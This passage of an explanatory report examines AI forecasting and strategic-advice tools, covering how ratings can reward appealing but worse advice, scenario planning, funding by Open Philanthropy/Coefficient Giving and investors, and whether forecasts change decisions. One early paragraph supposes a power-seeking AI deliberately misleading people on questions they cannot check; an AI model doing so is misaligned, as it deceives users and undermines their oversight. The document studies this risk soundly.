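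A simple model with invented numbers shows how ratings of advice can improve while the advice gets worse. Suppose a rating is the sum of the advice's quality and its appeal, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_q and σ_a. When developers select for higher ratings, quality accounts for an average fraction σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_a²) of the improvement. If σ_a is three times σ_q, that fraction is one tenth. Quality and appeal may also conflict, for instance because honest caveats make advice less attractive. If their correlation is −0.5 and σ_a is still three times σ_q, quality falls by about 0.07 on average for every point the rating rises.

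Forethought calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. It thought the risk was highest in conceptual research, where people often can't tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. For instance, bad reasoning about consciousness could lead people to hand the future to digital minds that have no experiences, or to mistreat ones that do. This can happen even if the tool has no aims of its own, but a power-seeking AI system could also deliberately mislead people on questions they can't check.

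AI systems used to judge the advice also need to be checked. If each generation of AI judges trains the next and passes on half of its bias, the original bias soon fades, but if each passes on 1.2 times its bias, the bias is about six times as large after ten generations. Developers may not know which is happening, because agreement between the judges would look the same in both cases.

Forethought proposed several remedies:

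- Researchers could work out what good calibration means for questions without a clear answer, study how existing tools mislead people, and build better ways to evaluate them.
- Developers could collect human judgements of wise decisions, though this becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other work.
- They could look for forms of self-play, in which a system learns from its own attempts, that there is good reason to think lead towards the truth.
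- Outsiders could audit the tools.

Forethought said it had no clear picture of what the solutions would look like. Human judgements help only where people can recognize good advice. Auditors can more easily show that a tool favours its maker than that its strategic advice is wise.

Forecasting is less exposed to the problem, except for very long-range questions. Requiring advisers, human or AI, to attach forecasts to their advice is therefore a practical partial remedy. Suppose a system recommends a clause requiring monthly inspections because it forecasts a less than 10% chance that any signatory will refuse them. If the government adopts the clause, people can score that forecast. Over many recommendations, they would learn whether the system's factual claims are reliable, although not whether monthly inspections were worth the strain on diplomatic relations.

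### Whether leaders need to do the exercise themselves

Even a tool that writes excellent scenarios could remove much of the benefit of scenario planning. In a comment on Forethought's article, a person with experience in strategic foresight argued that the main benefit often comes from gathering the relevant people in a room to think about the future for a while. The resulting report may matter less, and it isn't clear how often anyone reads it.

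The commenter warned that if the process were automated, decision-makers could lose their skill at imagining different futures, and future generations could come to feel more distant to them. The range of options could also shrink, because people with unwritten knowledge of the situation would no longer contribute. The UK civil service trains many policymakers and analysts in futures techniques, and the commenter worried that it would cut this training if software seemed to make it unnecessary.

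The oil company Shell provides an example in the commenter's favour. In the early 1970s, its planners prepared scenarios that included oil producers restricting supply. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that when the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind. However, one well-known success is weak evidence, because companies rarely publicize exercises that left them unprepared.

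Expert opinion also supports part of the objection. Epstein describes a 2025 study he co-authored, in which 16 experts on crisis exercises rated 40 features over three rounds. They agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important, but did not consider realism essential. If they are right, a more realistic simulation may add less than a good discussion afterwards. These experts work on exercises, though, and the study recorded their opinions, not how participants performed in a later crisis.

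Abdelwahed and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether scenario workshops reduce biases such as tunnel vision. A workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, often built around only two uncertainties, and an organisation can rarely repeat it whenever conditions change. Software may therefore widen the range of options if people use it to challenge their own ideas, but it won't do so automatically. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) asked a language model what could make business schools obsolete, and judged most of its scenarios similar to what an MBA student could produce.

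These findings favour using AI to prepare and support exercises, with officials still taking part. Before a meeting on the treaty, the system could draft 20 ways the treaty might fail, and the officials could choose three to act out. During the exercise, the system could quickly work out the consequences of an unexpected move. Afterwards, the officials could discuss why they missed a warning sign. A reply to the comment similarly said that tools should make much more scenario planning possible, rather than just deliver scenarios as a product.

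The commenter agreed with that aim but asked whether an organisation short of time and money would use the savings for more planning or something else. A funder could find out by randomly assigning teams of officials to a traditional workshop, an AI-supported workshop or an automated report. Several months later, every team would face the same simulated crisis, and assessors who didn't know how each team had prepared would judge the responses. The funder could also count how many exercises each team chose to run in the meantime.

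## Who has funded these tools, and how much

Most philanthropic money for forecasting has gone to human forecasters, and very little to AI forecasting systems. The largest known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Under its former name, it published 15 awards to four forecasting organisations, worth about $31.2 million in total. About $1.6 million of this, or 5%, was specifically for AI forecasting.

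"AI forecasting" can mean people predicting how AI will develop, or AI systems predicting anything from elections to treaties. The strategy concerns the second kind, so the figures below include a panel of human experts on AI under human forecasting. They exclude venture capital and trading profits.

### Money for human forecasting

In an early award, probably made in July 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for work on the future of machine learning. It disclosed that Carl Shulman, an outside adviser whose ideas Finnveden later drew on, had recommended the contract.

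Between 2022 and 2024, three larger grants worth $11.25 million paid for work on the Metaculus platform. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the first was meant to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens. The Good Ventures foundation has been Coefficient Giving's largest funder.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has received more than Metaculus. In February 2025 it won two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years, averaging $3.36 million a year. The grants were for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and the search for early warning signals, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Two earlier grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute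 — Science of Forecasting*, paid for a new forecasting platform and experiments with different techniques. The institute also received about $1.07 million for a panel of experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

Some smaller awards paid for software. Open Philanthropy's *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting* records $550,000 for Fatebook, which people use to log their predictions and score them later, and Quantified Intuitions, which helps them practise calibration. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes Squiggle, had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund by June 2022, according to *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The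 Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed when the exchange collapsed in late 2022.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $100,000 | Probably 2019 | Forecasts about machine learning |
| Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $5,500,000 | 2022 | Platform |
| Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $3,000,000 | 2023 | Platform |
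| Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | 2024 | Platform |
| Open Philanthropy | Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 | Probably 2022 | Research on techniques, new platform |
| Open Philanthropy | Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | Forecasting Research Institute | $1,071,000 | Unconfirmed | Panel of AI experts |
| Open Philanthropy | Forecasting Research Institute | $285,000 in three awards | Unconfirmed | Analysis of past forecasts, a prize for a report on a tournament, a project for forecasters who disagree about AI |
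| Open Philanthropy | Sage | $550,000 | Unconfirmed | Software for human forecasters |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | QURI | Over $650,000 | By June 2022 | Research and software |
| Future Fund | QURI | $200,000 | By June 2022 | Research and software |

This list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy also supported QURI, planning work by Tetlock in 2021, the forecasting platform INFER, and a University of Toronto platform for predicting the results of social science research. The amounts of those awards are unconfirmed, as is any funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given to forecasting tools since June 2022.

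### Money for AI forecasting

Only four of Open Philanthropy's 15 awards were specifically for AI systems that forecast. The largest, according to Good Ventures' *FutureSearch*, was $606,600 for FutureSearch to build a free public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* records $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments between language models and people. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* describes a $100,000 award to the institute for a collaboration with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of Halawi and colleagues' early forecasting system. The collaboration was presumably the start of ForecastBench. The fourth award paid FutureSearch to automate the writing of forecasting questions, which Good Ventures called a "key bottleneck" to wider use of forecasting tools.

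Several other programmes have been open to AI forecasting projects, including a call for proposals from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies. Their spending is harder to determine.

| Funder | Recipient or programme | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | FutureSearch | $606,600 | 2024 | Benchmark of geopolitical forecasts |
| Open Philanthropy | Metaculus | $532,400 | Probably 2024 | Tournaments between language models and people |
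| Open Philanthropy | Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Probably 2024 | Forecasting benchmark |
| Open Philanthropy | FutureSearch | $356,000 | Probably 2025 | Automatic question writing |
| Coefficient Giving | Call for AI forecasting and sound reasoning | $8–10 million planned, final amount unconfirmed | 2025–26 | New tools, research and tests |
| Foresight Institute | Call on automating research and forecasting | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Mainly open-source tools |
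| Future of Life Foundation | Fellowship on AI for human reasoning | Unconfirmed | 2025 | Early-stage projects |
| EA Funds | Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start, for all areas | 2026 | Mainly AI safety and governance |

About $1.24 million (78%) of Open Philanthropy's $1.6 million paid for benchmarks and tournaments, and the rest paid for question writing. Finnveden expected benchmarks to remain useful. None of the four awards funded a forecasting system that an official could use, a scenario tool or a system that gives strategic advice.

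ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments provide most of the public evidence that AI has caught up with top human forecasters, yet the awards made specifically for them total only $632,400. The two organisations that run them also had general grants to draw on, so the true cost was probably higher.

For the same reason, the 5% share for AI is a minimum. The Forecasting Research Institute can spend general support on ForecastBench, and Metaculus runs its bot tournaments on the platform that the larger grants improved. If a tenth of the institute's $10.08 million and of the $11.25 million for the platform supported AI work, the AI total would be about $3.7 million, or 12% of the $31.2 million, and most of the money would still have gone to human forecasting.

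The three benchmark and tournament awards came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, through a call for tests of language-model agents on important real-world tasks. Only the $356,000 for question writing came from its forecasting programme.

### Coefficient Giving's call and the end of its Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grantmaking area in February 2024, according to a question on the prediction market site Manifold, *Which forecasting projects/organizations will be recommended a grant from Open Philanthropy*. It had already been making forecasting grants for years as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

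The programme tried to shift towards AI mainly through the call for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. The forecasting team encouraged people to apply by 1 December 2025 for the first round of reviews, and Coefficient Giving expected the call to take most of the team's grantmaking time until the end of January 2026.

It planned to give $8–10 million, with a typical grant of $100,000 to $1 million for a project lasting between six months and two years. The money would have covered about 15 to 18 projects if the average grant were $550,000, the middle of that range. The planned total was five or six times the four earlier AI awards combined. Some of the money would have gone to fact-checkers, tests of truthfulness and other work outside forecasting.

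The first stage of the application asked for a description of up to 300 words, and Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than four hours on the form. The team then considered how likely the project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions. It set a higher bar for companies and individuals than for non-profit organisations. It also favoured applicants who had experience with high-stakes decision-makers or evidence that such decision-makers wanted the tool.

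Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with global catastrophic risks. It thought methods for accurate forecasting and sound reasoning would usually carry over from one subject to another, so experts in weather or supply chains could also apply for funding. That assumption is reasonable for data and software. A tool's accuracy in one subject is weaker evidence of its accuracy in another, as the difference between ForecastBench's dataset and market questions suggests.

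Coefficient Giving closed the call on 7 February 2026, a week after the earliest closing date it had first announced. On 25 February it added a notice that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, around when the last applicants would have expected replies, since Coefficient Giving had aimed to answer within six to eight weeks.

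Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It planned to keep the Forecasting Fund's page online until the end of 2026 as a record.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. A general shortage of money is unlikely to explain it. On 12 March, between the two notices, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far, and that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. He did not mention the Forecasting Fund.

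Berger's letter suggests some possible reasons, but they are speculative because he didn't connect them to forecasting. He wrote that grantmakers' time was scarce and that Coefficient Giving tries to move money to wherever an additional dollar would do the most good. Its grants for technical AI safety had more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million. A small forecasting team might have seemed more useful elsewhere, particularly if Berger agreed with critics who say that forecasts rarely change decisions. He also noted that new AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or subject experts had predicted.

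The total paid out under the call is unconfirmed. Coefficient Giving's pages for the call and the fund do not name the winners or list any forecasting award made since 30 March. Even a fifth of the planned amount would be $1.6–2 million, at least as much as the four earlier AI awards combined. The call could therefore have been the largest known philanthropic programme for AI forecasting and reasoning tools even if it paid out much less than planned.

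Coefficient Giving still funds work on AI risk after the closure, and most of the earlier AI forecasting money came through that funding. But a forecasting team that applies there will have to compete with projects that study AI safety directly. That should be easier for a team forecasting dangerous AI capabilities than for one building a general tool for foreign ministries, although a general tool might be just as useful when a government has to decide about an AI treaty.

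The Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to an online estimate. Published awards account for about two thirds of this: $10.08 million to the Forecasting Research Institute and a $356,000 grant to FutureSearch that probably dates from 2025. The remaining $5.5 million or so is unconfirmed but plausible, because the list of published awards is incomplete.

Even if it is correct, the $15.9 million is a poor measure of annual spending on AI tools because it includes all three years of the institute's grant. Counting only one year of that grant would reduce the total to about $9.2 million, even if the other recipients spent everything in 2025. Only the $356,000 is identifiably for AI forecasting.

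### Other programmes for new tools

The Foresight Institute's call is close to what the strategy proposes. The institute asks for AI systems that produce and compare forecasts about subjects such as AI capabilities, regulation and biological risks, and present them so that decision-makers can act on them. It argues that people can't keep forecasts and models up to date for every important technology and for how these technologies affect each other, but that AI systems could do so continuously. It favours open-source projects, partly to stop control of the tools from becoming too concentrated.

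One project it has supported is an open-source forecasting bot with its own research tools, apparently built by Metaculus. The call also covers automating scientific research, from reading papers to running experiments, so a total for the whole programme would be a poor measure of how much went to forecasting.

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone replying for the foundation said several projects were continuing, in several cases with its support. The foundation was considering more fellowships. When a reader asked about existing work on scenario planning, a commenter suggested a project called Deep Future but didn't say whether it had come from the fellowship. The number of fellows, the full list of projects and the cost are unconfirmed.

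A fellowship could be a good use of money if Forethought was right that a shortage of people to develop tools was the main constraint in 2026. It gives several people time to try an idea before any funder commits to a large grant. Paying for the successful projects afterwards is harder.

EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds connected to the effective altruism movement, opened its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 on average. In *Closing the LTFF*, a departing fund manager explained that many of the most exciting grants were legally complex or risked the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. The manager preferred to keep making such grants but accepted that the centre might not want to.

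The new fund concentrates on AI safety and governance, with forecasting as a supporting area. It started with about $1 million and hoped to raise much more. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. At $150,000 each, the initial money would pay for six or seven grants across all of its areas. A grant of that size could help someone build a first version of a forecasting tool, but it couldn't support a team of engineers for long. The fund says it is better suited to new projects than to established organisations.

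This leaves a gap for teams that have a working prototype and need a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's call covered that range. Other parts of Coefficient Giving might still support such a team, but the organization no longer has a dedicated forecasting fund.

QURI shows how hard it can be to sustain an organisation in this field. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announces that, after about seven years, the institute will keep Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub running but won't develop new software or do new research. Its founder, Gooen, left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He said he had recently felt constrained by his budget for computing power and had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon.

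Gooen didn't blame the change on the end of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund. But he said raising money was difficult, even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million, one year at a time. Most funders connected with effective altruism had turned to other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund had both been interested in work like QURI's, but both closed fairly quickly.

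Such short-lived funding is a particular problem for forecasting tools, because a two-year grant would end before anyone could score a tool's first five-year forecasts. A funder who wants officials to rely on a tool needs to plan for maintenance and scoring long after most of the engineering is finished.

These tools can be cheap to maintain. QURI has enough committed money to cover servers, software updates, and legal and accounting costs for at least four years. A forecasting system costs more to maintain because its developers must keep testing new models and pay for each forecast, but a small reserve could at least pay to preserve its past forecasts and keep scoring them.

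More funding may come. Berger expected the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and Gooen thought that donations from people who had become rich at Anthropic might improve the prospects for work like his, though he hadn't yet seen this happen.

### Government money

There is no confirmed figure for what governments spent on AI forecasting and strategy tools in 2025 and 2026, and no confirmed public programme devoted to them. Governments may still be paying for such tools through general AI contracts or secret intelligence budgets.

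Governments have paid for human forecasting, including Tetlock's tournaments. A similar public programme could pay for long-running tests of AI forecasts on questions that governments care about, such as whether states will comply with a treaty. It could also let officials help decide which questions developers test, how the tools explain their answers, and who can see what the officials ask. Philanthropists can fund the same tests, but they can't give developers access to a government's private records or decide how its ministries buy software.

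## Whether the market would have built the tools anyway

By 2026, investors were putting far more money into AI forecasting than philanthropists were. Mantic, a British forecasting company, raised $25 million that September, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). That is about 16 times the combined total of Open Philanthropy's four published awards for AI forecasting. If companies would have built the same tools by the same date, a grant to build them has no counterfactual impact, however good the tools are.

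### How a grant's effect can vanish

A company may build the tool before the grant produces anything. Forethought expected this to happen with many of the best opportunities. A funder who starts paying for a general forecasting system in late 2026 competes with at least six companies.

Private investors may also spend less when philanthropists fund the same work. Suppose investors plan to spend $1 million on a tool, a foundation adds $1 million, and the investors then cut their spending to $500,000. Total spending rises by only half the grant. Forethought warned that progress could return to its old path unless the funder kept paying.

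General models may overtake specialized tools. Forethought gives the example of machine translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of software obsolete. If developers stopped updating a forecasting tool with good scaffolding, general models would probably catch up within 6 to 12 months.

Developers can renew the lead by moving their scaffolding to each new model. Scaffolding now helps more than it used to, as *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* also found. The lead can therefore last through several generations of models, but only while someone pays for the updates.

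Finally, automation may make the tool easy to copy. Astral Codex Ten calls the forecasting start-ups' protection against competitors "pretty small" and expects the large AI companies to copy them. Copying is already fairly easy. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, the developers of the ten best bots in the autumn 2025 tournament spent anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. Among the 39 developers Metaculus surveyed, hours had almost no correlation with scores (0.08), although everyone who reported at least 80 hours won prize money.

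Forethought replied that these effects can be slow. If other developers take a year or two to adjust, users have a better tool in the meantime.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation gives $550,000, the middle of Coefficient Giving's planned range, to a team building a forecasting tool for officials. The team has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, its tool will be ready nine months before the next supplier's. But half of the team's effort replaces work that others would have done, so the foundation counts only half of the lead. The expected gain is:

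0.4 × 9 × 0.5 = 1.8 months

In this hypothetical grant, each expected month gained costs about $306,000. In the earlier timing model, where the tool's lag ranges from −12 to +24 months, an expected gain of 1.8 months gives a 5% chance of putting the tool ahead of the danger.

The inputs are multiplied together, so a 10% change in any one of them changes the result by 10%, but some could plausibly vary more than others. The table changes one input at a time.

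| Input | Range | Expected months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% to 60% | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Lead over the next supplier | 1 to 24 months | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| Share of effort that is truly extra | 10% to 90% | 0.4 to 3.2 |

The lead over the market matters most because it has no fixed upper limit. The gain would rise only to 4.5 months if success were certain, and only to 3.6 if the funding displaced no other effort. The lead can also disappear in a day if a large company releases the same feature.

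The inputs are also linked, so a funder who picks the projects most likely to succeed could end up with the ones that need a grant least. A popular product might have an 80% chance of success but a lead of only three months, with 80% of the effort displaced. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 3 × 0.2, or about half a month. A tool that no investor wants might have a 20% chance of success, a two-year lead and only 10% of the effort displaced, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 24 × 0.9, or 4.3 months.

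### What the market pays for

Prediction markets are the largest commercial use of forecasts about world events. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Anyone whose forecasts are more accurate than the market prices can make money. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026.

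Very little of this money rewards forecasts that would help a government. By Pew's figures, sport made up 79% of trading in July 2026, cryptocurrency 14% and politics less than 2%. Total trading grew 65-fold in two years, but trading on politics grew by about a fifth, from $735 million to $896 million. An earlier analysis, Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), found that all other topics combined, including the weather and what public figures will say in speeches, made up about a tenth of trading since July 2024.

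Professional traders have done little to change this. UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, which relays figures from Fortune, puts institutions' trading on Kalshi at $26.3 billion in October 2026, up from $623 million in April. Yet in the 30 days to 20 November, financial and economic contracts made up less than 1% of trading on the platform. There are a few exceptions, such as an environmental hedge fund that used a contract on California's auction of carbon emission permits to protect itself against a loss. So some policy questions do have paying customers, at least when the answer affects a price.

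The start-ups sell to a wider range of customers, though finance comes first. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic began with $4 million from investors including the trading firm DRW. An investor in its 2026 round told CNA that hedge funds and trading firms were especially eager customers because they could profit from good forecasts immediately. But companies and government agencies had also begun to use the system. The Straits Times reports that Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government.

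Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). It plans to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events. FutureSearch sells forecasts to the public. Preseen was still testing its service with a limited group in 2026. Lightning Rod's forecasting model came first in a live test on sport. The amount invested in each of the other three companies is unconfirmed.

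Trading firms also build their own systems. *AIA Forecaster*, discussed earlier for its results on ForecastBench, came from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its developers published their finding that a system forecasts better when it searches repeatedly and adapts to what it finds. Other developers can use that result without a grant. But a trading firm has little reason to publish a method that still gives it an advantage.

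Investors kept funding forecasting companies when philanthropic funders pulled back. Sooth Labs' fundraising became public less than a month after Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund became inactive, and Mantic's larger round followed in September. This makes it hard to argue that general forecasting systems still needed philanthropic money in 2026. They may have needed it in 2024, when the models were weaker and fewer investors were interested.

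### Grants that may have attracted investors

Early grants might have helped create this commercial interest. 80,000 Hours argues that a project can speed up later tools by attracting investment or building knowledge, even if competitors overtake it. If every hour of grant-funded work in the worked example leads others to add half an hour, the last factor rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the expected gain triples to 5.4 months.

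One possible example is Ought, a non-profit that used philanthropic grants to study how AI could help people reason. It developed Elicit, an AI research assistant intended to improve human judgement, then spun it out as a company that raised venture capital.

The venture capital may have come because grants had paid for early work that was too risky for investors, and Ought had then shown that the product worked. Or research assistants may have been attractive enough that someone would have funded one anyway. OpenAI and Google now offer "deep research" tools that also gather and summarize large amounts of information, so researchers would have had something similar without Elicit.

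The grants may therefore have mainly given researchers a specialized tool sooner. If a similar one would have appeared a year later, the grants gained at most a year, plus whatever other developers learned from Elicit. They may also have changed what the tool was like, because Ought, as a non-profit, could concentrate on good reasoning before it had to satisfy paying customers. To tell these effects apart, someone would need to know whether investors had turned down similar projects when Ought received its grants, and how Elicit compared with the first rival products.

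FutureSearch also received grants before it became known for trading. Open Philanthropy paid it for a public benchmark and for automatic question writing, not for the forecasting system it sells. A company has less reason to publish a benchmark than to build a product, so the benchmark grant is less likely to have replaced private spending. The question-writing grant is harder to judge, because a company can use large sets of questions to improve its own system.

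Philanthropy may have helped Mantic without giving it a grant. CNA's report on the $25 million round opens with Mantic's result in the Metaculus Cup, where it beat every human and all but one bot. Open Philanthropy had spent millions on the Metaculus platform, which gave an unknown company a public way to prove itself. But Mantic announced the round less than two weeks after the Cup ended, and investors may have agreed to it before the Cup ended.

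Mantic's founder, Toby Shevlane, had a reason besides profit to start the company. He got the idea while working at Google DeepMind, where he needed help predicting world events relevant to AI. A founder who takes private investment may care about more than traders' questions, but the company needs customers who can pay.

### Uses that markets neglect

80,000 Hours accepts that companies will build some of these tools anyway, and recommends looking for the gaps they leave. It expects good AI forecasters for financial trading, but sees much less commercial pressure to forecast other things or to help people reason about ethics. It also argues that companies can be slow to build things that would sell, citing the COVID-19 vaccine, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying technology in the mid-2000s. But nobody could have made a vaccine against that virus before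 it appeared in 2019, which weakens the example.

Rare catastrophes are a clearer case of neglect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain disaster happens within five years. It trades at 2 cents, but a trader knows the true chance is 1%. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 98 cents and expect to receive 99 cents, a gain of about 1% over five years. A savings account would usually pay more, so the trader has no reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest on the money. Traders also have no reason to bet that a disaster will happen if it would leave nobody to pay the winnings.

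Insurers and governments do pay for studies of disasters, but customers will probably spend much less on a forecast that helps avoid a global catastrophe than it is worth. Everyone benefits from avoiding the catastrophe, and a company can't charge everyone for that benefit.

Prediction markets also have trouble estimating the effects of policies. Traders can bet on how likely a dangerous training run is if a government signs a treaty, but the price may not show the treaty's effect. Suppose the government signs only when rivalry between AI powers is intense. In those conditions, the chance of a dangerous run is 40% without the treaty and 30% with it. When rivalry is mild, the government doesn't sign and the chance is 10%. A perfectly accurate market would put the chance at 30% if the government signs and 10% if it doesn't. An official could conclude from these prices that signing triples the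 risk, when it cuts the risk by a quarter.

Astral Codex Ten pointed out that no wording for such a market can fully solve this problem, because the market must pay out on what happens. An AI forecaster doesn't have to pay anyone, so a user can ask it directly about the treaty's effect. After FutureSearch saw a draft of the article, it added forecasts of this kind to its product. The gap had lasted until someone pointed it out, but FutureSearch then closed it without a grant. As with other conditional forecasts, nobody can fully check the answers.

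Performance in ethics is hard to measure because there is often no agreed answer. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to concentrate on tasks that are valuable and easy to measure, and to fix glaring factual mistakes because these drive customers away. It thought subtler errors and biases would survive because they don't hurt sales, so it wanted to fund improvements that AI companies "may not provide by default".

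### Whether trading systems can answer the neglected questions

A forecasting system built for traders will accept almost any question, so a funder may not need a separate system for neglected questions. Astral Codex Ten tested this by asking Preseen the same question about halving respiratory infections that it had asked FutureSearch. Preseen estimated the probability at 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7% and within a human superforecaster's range of 5% to 10%.

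Existing systems already provide, at low cost, part of what a grant for a new tool would buy. An answer from FutureSearch cost $8, while Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. For $10,000, a charity could ask FutureSearch about 1,250 questions at $8 each.

But the similar answers don't show that the systems are right, because the systems may rely on the same language models and published sources. Their makers have also profited mainly from questions that resolve much sooner. The ForecastBench results suggested that some systems also rely on market prices, which don't exist for most neglected questions.

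Astral Codex Ten then asked about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. The article's author, who supports such a treaty, thought the question was probably too different from those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He noted that AI experts had sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters.

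The difference of 1.2 percentage points between the two answers is large for someone deciding how much to spend on a campaign. If a treaty were worth $1 billion to a funder, a 1% chance of it would be worth $10 million and a 2.2% chance $22 million.

The difference would barely show up in ordinary accuracy scores. If the true chance is 1%, the worse forecast adds only 0.000144 to the expected Brier score. A tester would need about 1,100 independent questions of this kind for the average difference to be twice its standard error. A company has little reason to run such a test when its customers mostly ask about more likely events. A philanthropic funder could pay for this test, or for tests on past questions about the effects of policies, and then publish which commercial systems did best.

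Cheaper forecasting may also help markets cover more questions. Astral Codex Ten expects AI agents to bet on questions that ordinary users write, including ones that have too little money at stake to interest skilled humans today. This could fill many gaps in near-term policy forecasting, but it wouldn't make long bets on rare disasters much more attractive, because traders would still have to tie up their money for years.

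The case for using philanthropic money to build another general forecasting system is therefore weak. There is a better case for testing existing systems on neglected questions and for building tools for reasoning about ethics. On ethical questions, a trading system can at most forecast the consequences of each choice.

### Measuring the difference a grant makes

Funders could measure counterfactual impact (also called additionality) by comparing projects that received grants with similar projects that didn't. The cleanest method is a lottery, in which a funder picks winners at random from proposals it considers about equally good. It would then follow every team for several years and record which ones built their tools, with or without a grant, when they finished and how well the tools worked.

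Coefficient Giving may already have the data for a rougher comparison, because some good projects may have missed out on funding only because it closed its Forecasting Fund. If most of them went ahead with other money, grants to similar projects probably made little difference. The result would be imprecise because there would be few such projects.

A lead over the next supplier is easier to measure. If a grant-funded system reaches a certain score on ForecastBench in March and the first system built without a grant reaches it in December, the lead is nine months. This would overstate the grant's effect if the second team copied the first, or if the grant discouraged another team from starting. Evaluators could check for this by asking investors and rival developers what they had planned before the grant.

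Before making a grant, a foundation could also ask independent forecasters when an equivalent tool would become available without the grant, and record their answers. If the foundation then made the grant, nobody could score that forecast directly, but the same forecasters' predictions for projects it turned down could still be scored.

In its call, Coefficient Giving asked applicants how their approach differed from what was already standard, but not what they would do without a grant. Its higher bar for companies may have screened out some projects that investors would have funded. It is unconfirmed whether any funder has published an estimate of how much earlier its grants made these tools available.

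## Whether forecasts change decisions

An accurate and cheap forecasting tool reduces risk only if people with power act on its forecasts. Officials and executives have had access to good human forecasts for more than a decade but have mostly not used them. In 2026, this led to a public argument over whether philanthropists should fund forecasting at all.

### The case for stopping

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) argued that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting without demonstrably improving any decision. Abramovitch is a successful forecaster who held first place on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and made a five-figure sum on real-money markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

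Abramovitch compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, whose enthusiasts also started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve. Donors to other causes can point to results such as hens living outside cages, or about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. Some donors defend forecasting as hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are unlikely to succeed in the hope that a few do enormous good. Abramovitch replied that this approach also requires dropping the projects that fail. He suspected that funding continued because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture. It is an enjoyable game, and a player who moves a market from 57% to 53% can feel that the world has become better informed.

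He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly have paid teams to answer important questions, but they paid for platforms and software instead.

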